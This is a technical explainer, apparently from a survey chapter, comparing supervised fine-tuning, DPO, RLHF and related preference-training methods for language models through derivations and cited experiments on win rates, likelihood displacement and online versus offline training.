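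RAFT and ReST, both from 2023, work roughly this way, with a reward model in place of the labellers. RAFT samples several answers to each prompt, fine-tunes on the highest-scoring ones and repeats. ReST samples a large batch and fine-tunes on the answers above a score threshold, and it can repeat the fine-tuning several times with rising thresholds before sampling again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why new samples matter. Without negative examples, the loss favours keeping the model close to the distribution of its data, which limits how much it can improve on one batch.

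*Agent Q* (2024), a paper on autonomous agents, reports that these methods had tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning at text generation, especially reasoning, and found largely the same in its own experiments. It also notes that the methods have no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the number of training rounds has to limit how far the model moves.

Developers still use the approach in 2026, often as a stage before reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer. In each round, it collects new action sequences that passed a check, adds them to all the earlier ones, and repeats SFT from the same base checkpoint to avoid drift. It then uses reinforcement learning to get past a plateau.

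Keeping the old data would lower the win rate if the answers differed in quality. A model trained on equal parts of first-round and second-round chosen answers would ideally win 73% of comparisons with the starting model, instead of the 80% from second-round answers alone. Keeping old data does less harm when a program checks the answers, because earlier successes remain valid. Suppose half of the starting model's attempts at a task succeed and all successes are equally good. The target of SFT on the successes alone then always succeeds, so a single round is enough to reach the best possible result. This target wins 75% of comparisons with the starting model, since half of them are ties between two successes and a tie counts as half a win. Later rounds are still useful because the improved model can solve tasks on which the earlier one never succeeded.

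### SFT as a bound on the reinforcement learning objective

Repeated sampling, scoring and training looks a lot like reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection exact: SFT on selected data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Let $R(y)$ be a reward of zero or more. The expected reward of the trained model can be written as an average over the starting model's answers:

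$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

Any positive number $u$ is at least $1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[R(y)\,(\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log p(y))\big]$$

Only $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ depends on the parameters. If the reward is 1 for answers the developer keeps and 0 for the rest, maximising the right-hand side is the same as SFT on the kept answers.

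The same step works for preference pairs. With $h$ as the reward, $J$ is the win rate over the starting model, and the bound becomes

$$W(\theta) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{chosen}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log p(y)\big]$$

If SFT raises the log probability of new chosen answers by 0.1 on average, the model must win at least 55% of comparisons with its starting point. In the example with four summaries, the average increase is 0.174, so the bound guarantees a win rate of at least 58.7%. The true win rate is 65.6%.

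The two sides are equal when $\pi_\theta = p$, but because the SFT loss is mass-covering, the gap can become very large as the model moves away from $p$. For example, a model that always writes the best summary gives the other three zero probability. Over half of the chosen answers are among those three, so the average log probability of the chosen answers is minus infinity and the bound is useless, even though the model's win rate is 0.875.

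Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance weights, which account for how far the model has moved from the distribution that produced the data. In the ideal case with many ranked answers, a developer could multiply the weight of each chosen answer by its probability after the first round divided by its probability before. SFT with these weights would raise the win rate from 67% to 75% without new samples or labels. New pairs would raise it to 80%, because they compare answers with those of the improved model. Qin and Springenberg report that their weighted SFT is competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms and reaches 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems.

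### A very small signal

The ideal figures are hard to reach because the chosen answers look so much like the model's other answers. SFT can reduce the expected loss by at most the KL divergence from the target to the starting model. For chosen answers, that is at most 0.19 nats per answer, however long the answer is. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of one half, the total loss is 139 nats, so improving the win rate from 50% to 67% would lower the loss by only 0.14%. For best-of-8, the loss could fall by about 1.2 nats, or 0.9%. Nearly all the rest of the loss comes from free choices of wording, which a network can easily fit instead when data is limited.

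This probably explains why Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the starting model when they fine-tuned on best-of-n samples, although the target with eight samples would beat that model in 89% of comparisons. They called the method valid in theory but inefficient in its use of data, and developed an alternative that also trains on the worst samples.

### Where SFT met its prediction and RLHF did not

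*Preference learning made easy* tested the predictions for SFT, DPO and RLHF with Pythia-2.8B on two public datasets: OpenAssistant, whose answers people had ranked, and Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting models had trained on all the answers in these datasets, both chosen and rejected. This made their output resemble the answers in the pairs, so the theorem applied at least approximately.

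The researchers also trained a judge on the original preferences and made its verdicts more decisive, so that a 60% preference became 88%. They used this judge both to relabel the pairs and to score the results, so the labels and the final evaluation followed exactly the same preferences. Testing the formula requires this match, which rarely occurs in practice.

On OpenAssistant, SFT's win rate matched its predicted value. DPO's did too when $\beta$ was large, but not when it was small. RLHF's win rate fell well short of its prediction. It should rise over the starting model as $\beta$ shrinks, and also when the judge supplies the reward in place of a learned reward model, but it did not rise in either case.

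| $\beta$ | OpenAssistant, reward model | OpenAssistant, judge as reward | Anthropic, reward model | Anthropic, judge as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 62.05% | 49.55% | 70.46% | 41.99% |
| 0.01 | 63.95% | 44.34% | 63.93% | 55.13% |
| 0.1 | 66.72% | 53.66% | 69.44% | 50.28% |
| 1 | 58.45% | 46.15% | 54.60% | 48.55% |

The perfect reward gave a worse result in all eight cases, and in five of them the trained model lost to the starting model, probably because PPO failed to find the optimum. Across the many variants the researchers tried, training loss predicted win rate better than the choice of objective did. They also tried subtracting the score of an answer by the starting model from each reward, which does not change the optimum. This raised the win rate from 67% to 73% on OpenAssistant with $\beta = 0.1$, but lowered it from 70% to 52% on Anthropic's data with $\beta = 0.001$.

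RLHF's best results in the table, 67% and 70%, are close to the two-thirds limit for SFT on chosen answers, so RLHF gained little from its higher theoretical limit in these runs. The experiment is small, with one model size and 100 test prompts, and the researchers tried only three learning rates for PPO. SFT also had the easier task, since matching its prediction required only a small change to the model. A better-tuned RLHF run might well have come closer to its prediction.

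### When other models write the answers

The theorem no longer applies when the answers come from a model other than the one being trained. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, distinguishes two ways to build SFT datasets automatically. In strong-to-weak distillation, a stronger model writes the examples, and in iterative self-evolution, the model trains on its own output. The two-thirds limit applies to the second. If every answer by a stronger model beats every answer by the starting model, then imitating the stronger model would ideally win 100% of comparisons with the starting model, even if the training answers were picked at random.

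Training on another model's preferred answers can also give a win rate below 50% against the starting model. Suppose the other model's answers are spread evenly over the lower half of the starting model's range of quality. Imitating random answers then gives a win rate of 25%, and imitating the better of each pair gives 33%. Something like this may have happened when further SFT on chosen answers lowered the scores of Olmo 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The flat result for SFT on chosen summaries in the DPO project is also hard to compare with the theorem, because those summaries did not come from the starting model.

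In the multilingual experiments by Aakanksha and colleagues, two models larger than the trained one, Command R+ and the 35-billion-parameter Aya 23, wrote the answers to the safety prompts, and many of the general answers were translated from an English dataset. The 67.4% win rate of SFT on chosen answers is almost equal to the theoretical limit only by coincidence. Part of the gain may come from imitating larger models, and the comparison with SFT on randomly selected answers controls for this. If the trained model had written the answers itself, SFT on random ones would ideally have changed nothing.

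DPO's advantage in these experiments depended on which harms the safety examples covered. The researchers distinguished global harms, which people recognise everywhere, from local harms, which people recognise only if they know a culture or its history. When the examples covered both kinds, SFT on chosen answers and DPO after SFT did about equally well, with 10.5% and 10.6% harmful answers on local prompts and 12.6% and 12.9% on global ones. When the examples covered only local harms, DPO produced fewer harmful answers than SFT, with 7.6% against 10.9% on local prompts and 8.0% against 11.0% on global ones.

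Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) compared training methods in more detail in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. Thirteen models, from older summarisers to GPT-4-turbo, summarised 14,000 documents, including news, medical papers and meetings. Llama3-70B-Instruct checked how many sentences in each summary were faithful to the document, how many of the document's key facts the summary covered, and how many of its sentences matched a key fact. The researchers trained Llama3-8B-Instruct in several ways: by SFT on human summaries, by SFT on the best of the thirteen summaries of each document, and by DPO on pairs whose chosen summary scored well and whose rejected summary scored at least 20 points lower.

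| Training | Faithful | Complete | Concise | Average of the three | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.696 |
| SFT on human summaries | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.645 | 0.516 |
| SFT on best model summaries | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.672 | 0.588 |
| DPO, 13,000 pairs | 0.914 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.707 | not given |
| DPO, 92,000 pairs | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

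Song and colleagues compare the methods by the average of all four measures. SFT on the best summaries barely raised that average, from 0.648 to 0.651, while DPO reached 0.723. But the last measure only scores how well a summary avoids the document's own phrases. SFT made the model copy more, which lowered this score and hid an improvement on the three measures of content, where SFT on the best summaries gained 4 points and DPO gained 10.

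Human summaries were the worst source of demonstrations for faithfulness. They included the CNN and *Daily Mail* highlights, which OpenAI had already found to contain facts that are not in the articles. The model trained on human summaries wrote the most concise summaries in the table. The evaluation also took its list of key facts from human summaries, which probably helped that model.

SFT also used less data, with one summary per document and about 14,000 in all, while the full DPO run used 92,000 pairs. When DPO is trained on only 13,000 pairs, its lead over SFT on the best summaries falls from 6.2 points to 3.5. The comparison is still not exact, because 13,000 pairs contain almost twice as many summaries as the SFT data and may cover fewer documents. The scores also come from the same kind of automatic check that selected the training summaries. Human raters confirmed that DPO improved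 on the starting model, but they did not rate the SFT models.

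## What does the rejected answer add?

SFT on the chosen answers leaves half of the text in every preference pair unused. DPO trains on both halves, and its gradient shows what it does with them. For a single pair, the gradient of the SFT loss is

$$-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

and the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_\theta(y_l)-\Delta_\theta(y_w)]\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

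An SFT step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up. A DPO step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with equal weight, and the factor $\sigma$ scales both pushes. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor starts at 0.5. It drops to 0.27 once the chosen answer has gained 10 nats on the rejected one, and to 0.007 after a gain of 50. If the chosen answer has instead lost 10 nats, the factor is 0.73, so the pushes are strongest on pairs where training has moved the model the wrong way.

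The factor measures the change since the reference policy, not whether the model ranks the pair correctly. In an example from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* with $\beta = 1$, the reference policy puts the rejected answer 3 nats ahead, and training has cut this lead to 1. The factor is already down to 0.12, although the rejected answer is still more likely. Even under a reference model that had already been through preference training, the rejected answer was more likely in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. After an ordinary DPO run, the chosen answer was more likely in only 55.9% of held-out pairs. The paper's variant, HyPO, raised this share to 60.4% by treating the reference as neutral on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly.

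### The same direction at first

When both answers come from the model in its current state, the rejected ones don't initially send training in a new direction. This follows from a property of any probability distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Half of the model's answers end up as chosen and half as rejected, so the average gradient over the rejected answers is the negative of the average over the chosen ones. Substituting this into the DPO gradient, with the factor at 0.5, gives $\beta$ times the SFT gradient. Averaged over many pairs, the first DPO step is therefore in the same direction as an SFT step on the chosen answers.

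The rejected answers make the estimate of that direction less noisy. Each pair supplies two samples instead of one, which roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of pairs would for SFT. This helps because the preference signal in the chosen answers is tiny compared with the variation in their wording.

The two methods differ after the first step. SFT moves towards the distribution of the chosen answers and stops there, so its win rate can't pass two thirds. DPO has no such stopping point, and keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers until the factor that scales its gradient is almost zero. If other models wrote the answers, the cancellation fails and the two methods can differ from the start.

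### Rejected text that rises with the chosen text

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model from Meta, on only the chosen answers in Anthropic's conversations and tracked the log probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers. The two rose together, and some rejected answers became more likely than the chosen ones.

Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the rejected answer's probability to the cross-entropy loss, which contains no penalty for that answer. This is only part of the explanation. Cross-entropy lowers the probability of every alternative token, but only at the positions of the chosen answer, so its effect on the rejected answer depends on how the network generalises. OPT-350M was a pretrained model that still had to learn to write dialogue. Both answers in a pair are dialogue, so learning the format probably raised the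 probability of both.

Likelihood training therefore does not always cause this rise. In the earlier example of four summaries that a model writes equally often, perfect SFT on the chosen answers raises their log probability by 0.17 on average and lowers that of the rejected answers by 0.62. A model that already writes in the right format should behave more like this example than like OPT-350M.

### Why simple subtraction fails

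If the rejected answer should become less likely, the obvious method is to subtract its log probability from the objective:

$$\max_\theta\; \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues call this the unlikelihood baseline. They tried it on film reviews with four values of $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 1, but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output there was mostly meaningless. Given a Reddit post about a girl who didn't reply to messages, the model wrote "girl" and then repeated the word "when" until the end. They attribute such output to minimising a likelihood without constraint.

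The damage comes from the gradients on the token scores. The gradient that raises the chosen answer's probability shrinks as its tokens approach a probability of one, but the gradient that lowers the rejected answer's probability never fades, because $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ has no lower bound. When a rejected token's probability is down to one in a thousand, the gradient on its score is still 0.999 times $\alpha$. Eventually, nearly all of the gradient goes toward making improbable text even less probable. This also harms good answers, because rejected answers are mostly ordinary English and the same weights produce both.

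Lowering the probability of a rejected token can also lower the probability of tokens that weren't rejected. In the earlier example, the next word is "nervous" with probability 0.6, "bored" with 0.3 and "anxious" with 0.1. If "bored" is rejected, a step of size 1 lowers its score by 0.7 and raises the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.6 and 0.1. The new probabilities are 0.81 for "nervous", 0.11 for "bored" and 0.08 for "anxious". "Nervous" gains all the probability that the other two lose, although nothing was wrong with "anxious". Many such steps can leave a single token with nearly all the probability, which may be how "when" became so likely.

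DPO avoids the worst of this because its factor shrinks as the gap grows. An older kind of unlikelihood training, which Hong and colleagues cite, has a different safeguard. It penalises unwanted tokens by $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient with respect to the token's score is $p$, so the push fades as the token's probability approaches zero. The baseline in the DPO paper has neither safeguard, so its failure is weak evidence about negative examples in general.

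### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO has a weakness of its own, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers and can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose that with $\beta = 0.1$ the log probability of the chosen answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 10. The gap grows by 8, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.37. But the chosen answer is now about one-seventh as likely as before, and the probability taken from both answers has moved to text that is in neither of them.

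Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability shifts to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. Earlier papers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers, interference between many examples or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and using single tokens as the chosen and rejected answers.

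| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable gains by tokens of another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
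| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

(The figures are averages over ten prompts and show the largest drop during training. In the rows marked "None", the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word.)

Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" could make it say "Yes". This also happened in models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning.

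This would be impossible if training could set each token's score separately, because the DPO gradient would raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave "Yes" alone. But a network computes all the scores from one internal vector, so a step that changes this vector changes every score. Imagine that the vector is a single number that measures negation, and that each token's score is this number multiplied by a weight of 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". The quickest way to raise "No" relative to "Never" is then to reduce the number, which lowers the score of "No" and raises that of "Yes".

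| | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score per step | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Probability at the start | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| After two steps | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" grows at every step, as DPO requires. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but in the analysis by Razin and colleagues, the update likewise follows the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. When the tokens are similar, that difference may have little to do with the meaning they share.

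For longer answers, they derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen answer, and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score, called CHES, is

$$\langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can set the internal vectors freely. Even so, the score identified the pairs responsible for most of the displacement in two public datasets, while other measures of similarity did not.

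In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A model that already refuses most unsafe requests often produces two refusals for a preference pair. Training then lowers the probability of both, and some of that probability moves to responses that comply. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

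In ordinary conversation, preventing displacement seems to matter less. In 2026, Pang and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, and all of them scored lower than plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
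| DPO on the 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPOP | 4.53% | 4.04% |

DPOP, from 2024, adds a penalty inside the DPO loss whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. In the example with falls of 2 and 10, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, but with a penalty weight of 5 it would rise to 0.80.

These results don't contradict the refusal experiment. Other models wrote the UltraFeedback answers, so keeping the chosen answers probable holds the model to text that may be no better than its own. Displacement is probably benign for many of these prompts, since a request for exercise tips has many good answers, but it does harm when the prompt asks for help with a crime and only one kind of answer is acceptable. Pang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune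 these remedies well.

### Likelihood as part of the preference loss

The usual remedy for displacement adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Iterative reasoning preference optimisation, a 2024 method for multi-step reasoning problems, uses this combination. The term makes sense there if the chosen answer is correct, because a correct solution is worth keeping likely for its own sake.

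*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives the term a theoretical justification. Its starting point is that a finite set of pairs leaves the rewards of many answers uncertain, and a policy can exploit answers whose estimated reward is too high. The paper therefore looks for the policy that does best against a hostile reward model. The adversary picks the reward $r$ that minimises

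$$\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r)$$

The last term penalizes the adversary with a high loss if it chooses a reward that contradicts the labels. The term with $\pi_{\text{base}}$, a fixed baseline policy, removes the freedom to add a constant to every reward.

The SFT loss appears when one solves for the policy first, assuming that the order of the two optimisations can be swapped. For a given reward, the best policy $\pi_r$ is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the first and third terms in the bracket then add up to $\beta \log Z(x)$. Writing the reward of the baseline answers in terms of $\pi_r$, as DPO does, produces another $\beta \log Z(x)$ with the opposite sign. What remains is

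$$\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_r(y\mid x) + \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r)$$

The second logarithm is a constant. The first is the SFT loss on the baseline's answers, and the reward-model loss, written in terms of $\pi_r$, is the DPO loss. If the baseline policy is the source of the chosen answers, the result is DPO plus SFT on those answers, with $\lambda = \eta\beta$. In this account, the SFT term protects against the answers that displacement can favour, which look good only because the preference pairs contain no evidence against them.

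In practice the term may add little. *Mitigating Mismatch* (2026) tested several weights for it. With the best one, 0.03, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, and the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. A win rate near 22% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the improvement could be chance. The simplest form of HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.8% and a raw win rate of 28.5%.

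A weight of 0.03 is probably too small to prevent displacement at all. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the largest weight in the sweep, the two terms were about equal when training began, which implies an SFT loss of about 1.4. That is plausible per token but far too low for a whole answer, so the SFT loss was presumably averaged over tokens. In the example with falls of 2 and 10, the DPO loss drops by 0.32, while the chosen answer's fall, if it has 40 tokens, adds only 2/40 × 0.03, or 0.0015, to the weighted SFT term. The share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer was more likely than the rejected one hardly changed, from 55.9% to 56.3%.

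ORPO starts from the other end and makes likelihood the main ingredient. It has no reference policy and no separate SFT stage. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus $\lambda$ times

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}\right)$$

where $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the average probabilities per token (geometric means) of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose $P_w$ is 0.5 and $P_l$ is 0.4, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the value for Mistral-7B. The gradient then pushes the chosen answer up with a weight of 1.08 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.07. ORPO is thus SFT with a mild correction, whereas DPO gives the two answers equal weight.

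Hong and colleagues reported large gains from this correction. On the first version of AlpacaEval, Phi-2 won 48.4% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. However, the baselines look weak. The SFT model won only 0.11% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the equivalent Llama-2 runs produced output that the researchers couldn't evaluate. Later tests have not reproduced the advantage over DPO. When Pang and colleagues evaluated public Llama-3-8B models in 2026, the ORPO model had a raw win rate of 7.1%, compared with 16.8% for DPO.

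Likelihood training is therefore part of several preference methods as well as the baseline for them, so comparisons should separate the effect of each part. ORPO should be compared with the same run at $\lambda = 0$, which is SFT on the chosen answers. DPO with an SFT term needs two comparisons, one without the DPO term and one without the SFT term. Adding SFT can also help on one test and hurt on another. MixDPO, which mixes DPO and SFT, beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse on Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests. With Llama-3-8B, its win rate on Arena-Hard was 16.6%, against 20.4% for plain DPO.

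### Preference losses without preference data

A developer who has only demonstrations can still build preference pairs. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, uses the demonstration as the chosen answer and the current model's answer as the rejected one, then trains with a loss like DPO's. After a round of training, the improved model writes new rejected answers.

Training on these pairs is close to SFT. The average gradient over the model's own answers is zero, as used above, so on average the rejected side contributes nothing to the first step, which points in the SFT direction. The end point is also the same, because nothing distinguishes the two sides of a pair once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations. Any gain over SFT has to come from getting closer to this end point with limited data and training. The GPT-2 experiment on Shakespeare's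 sonnets, which used pairs of this kind, showed hardly any gain.

Fan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a preference loss without any rejected answers. Their method, PoFT, compares two models on the same demonstration. The loss is low when the model in training gives the demonstration a higher probability than existing chat models do. Its gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by

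$$\tau = \frac{P_{\text{chat}}}{P_{\text{chat}} + P_\theta}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the trained model's average probability per token and $P_{\text{chat}}$ is the geometric mean of the same quantity over the chat models. If the trained model is at 0.3, a demonstration that the chat models put at 0.5 gets a weight of 0.63, and one that they put at 0.1 gets 0.25. PoFT therefore works as a soft filter that trusts the chat models to recognise good demonstrations.

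Fan and colleagues used three chat models and averaged the results over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B, SFT | Mistral-7B, PoFT | Llama-3-8B, SFT | Llama-3-8B, PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 63.26 | 63.74 | 65.71 | 65.90 |
| ShareGPT | 63.67 | 64.08 | 65.44 | 65.66 |
| OpenHermes | 61.94 | 63.52 | 63.06 | 65.23 |

PoFT's gains over SFT are clear only for OpenHermes, the dataset on which the chat models' probabilities varied most. Part of the gain for Llama comes from when the models were tested, because its SFT model got worse in late epochs. The lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.1 when averaged over all epochs after the first. PoFT and SFT differed little on tests with a judge. PoFT also uses three finished chat models that plain SFT doesn't, so its lead doesn't show that training with a preference loss gets more from the same demonstrations.

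### Does the chosen or the rejected answer matter more?

The experiments on answer quality suggest that the contrast between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, fine-tuning on chosen answers from weaker models made the model worse, but DPO still improved it when those answers were paired with even worse ones.

To vary the contrast between answers, Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two ratings and trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Larger differences produced better models. They also trained on 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same high rating and, separately, on 2,000 in which both had the same low rating. Whether the shared rating was high or low made little difference. For Llama-3-8B, DPO gave a raw win rate of 6.3% on the high-rated pairs and 7.6% on the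 low-rated pairs, both below the starting model's 10.2%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 2.4% and 1.9%, slightly above the starting model's 1.2%.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. When two answers have the same rating, the choice of which to label as better is close to arbitrary, so DPO had almost nothing to learn from either group. A large difference in rating also usually means both a better chosen answer and a worse rejected one. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that keeps one answer in each pair fixed and varies the quality of the other.

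## Does it matter that the model learns from its own samples?

SFT and DPO train on text that exists before training starts. RLHF is usually on-policy, meaning that the policy keeps generating new answers during training and a reward model scores them. One argument for on-policy training is that it reduces exposure bias, because the model trains on the kind of text it will have to continue in use. On-policy methods often do better, which is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same preference pairs that DPO uses, so its scores add no information about what people prefer.

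*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* formalises the puzzle with a theorem that, under certain conditions, RLHF and a direct fit to the preference labels produce the same policy. The "likelihood" in the title includes the likelihood of preference labels, which DPO maximises, so the theorem doesn't show that RLHF is equivalent to SFT on demonstrations.

### Two routes to one policy

The direct route looks for the policy that makes the labels most probable. Without a reference policy, this is

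$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

RLHF first fits a reward model to the same labels. Suppose the reward functions it can represent are exactly the log probabilities of the policies the policy network can represent. Fitting the reward model then maximises the same likelihood over the same set as fitting the policy directly, so if the direct fit gives $\hat\pi$, the reward model is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning stage maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which stands in for the KL penalty. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which is $\hat\pi$.

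Suppose labellers prefer summary B of the beach post to summary A 73% of the time, and these are the only two possible answers. The direct route gives B a probability of 73%. The reward model scores B higher by 1, and the optimal policy for that score also produces B 73% of the time.

The proof requires the two sets to match and both optimisations to be exact. A version with a reference policy also requires that the network can represent the optimal policies. Neither version depends on the number of pairs or how well they cover the possible answers.

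Another theorem in the paper shows that if self-play fine-tuning uses a linear loss, its expected update equals that of SFT at every step, so the model's own samples add only noise to the update.

### The same optimiser with old and new text

In practice the two routes differ. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project. They used the DPO loss for both routes, so that a difference between PPO and DPO couldn't affect the result.

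The researchers trained the offline model on the stored pairs. For the online model, they first fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed a new pair. Apart from the pairs, the settings were identical.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline model's, and this gap stayed about the same when both had less preference data. Both models received the same number of updates, and the researchers had tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results. A round of online training also improved a finished DPO model more than a second pass through the stored pairs did. These gains are in addition to any that DPO had already made over SFT.

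### Is a judge easier to learn than a writer?

The paper tests several explanations for the gap and finds evidence against most of them.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Offline training controls the distance from the reference policy less well | Both models had the same regulariser, and in earlier work an added KL penalty did not fully close the gap |
| More samples make the optimum easier to find, as extra clues make a Sudoku easier | Nearly tripling the online training data with new prompts barely changed the win rate |
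| Reward models can make use of more varied data than policies can | Online training still improved a DPO model when the SFT model had written all the stored pairs |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also better on familiar ones, which this doesn't explain |

The researchers also doubt that a model's own samples have value in themselves, because the labels on them come from a reward model trained only on the old data. Their third test leaves room to question this. When the SFT model had written the stored pairs, one round of online training from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. The stored text was already on-policy, and the advantage of new samples disappeared. GPT-4o also replaced human labellers in this test, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that part of the usual gap comes from who wrote the pairs.

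The paper's preferred explanation is that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model that judges routes only has to learn that those reaching the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a model that walks the maze has to learn the right direction at every junction. If networks need less data to learn simpler functions, the reward model can learn to judge routes well even when a policy trained on the same pairs would still get many junctions wrong. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple judge.

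DPO can't take this shortcut, although its policy also implies a score for each answer. That score is a sum over tokens, and to score each token correctly the network has to estimate how good the possible continuations are, which is as hard as writing well. In the experiments, ordinary reward models predicted held-out labels better than policies fitted directly to the labels, and DPO policies predicted them worst. The three ranked in the same order when each was used to select the best of many summaries.

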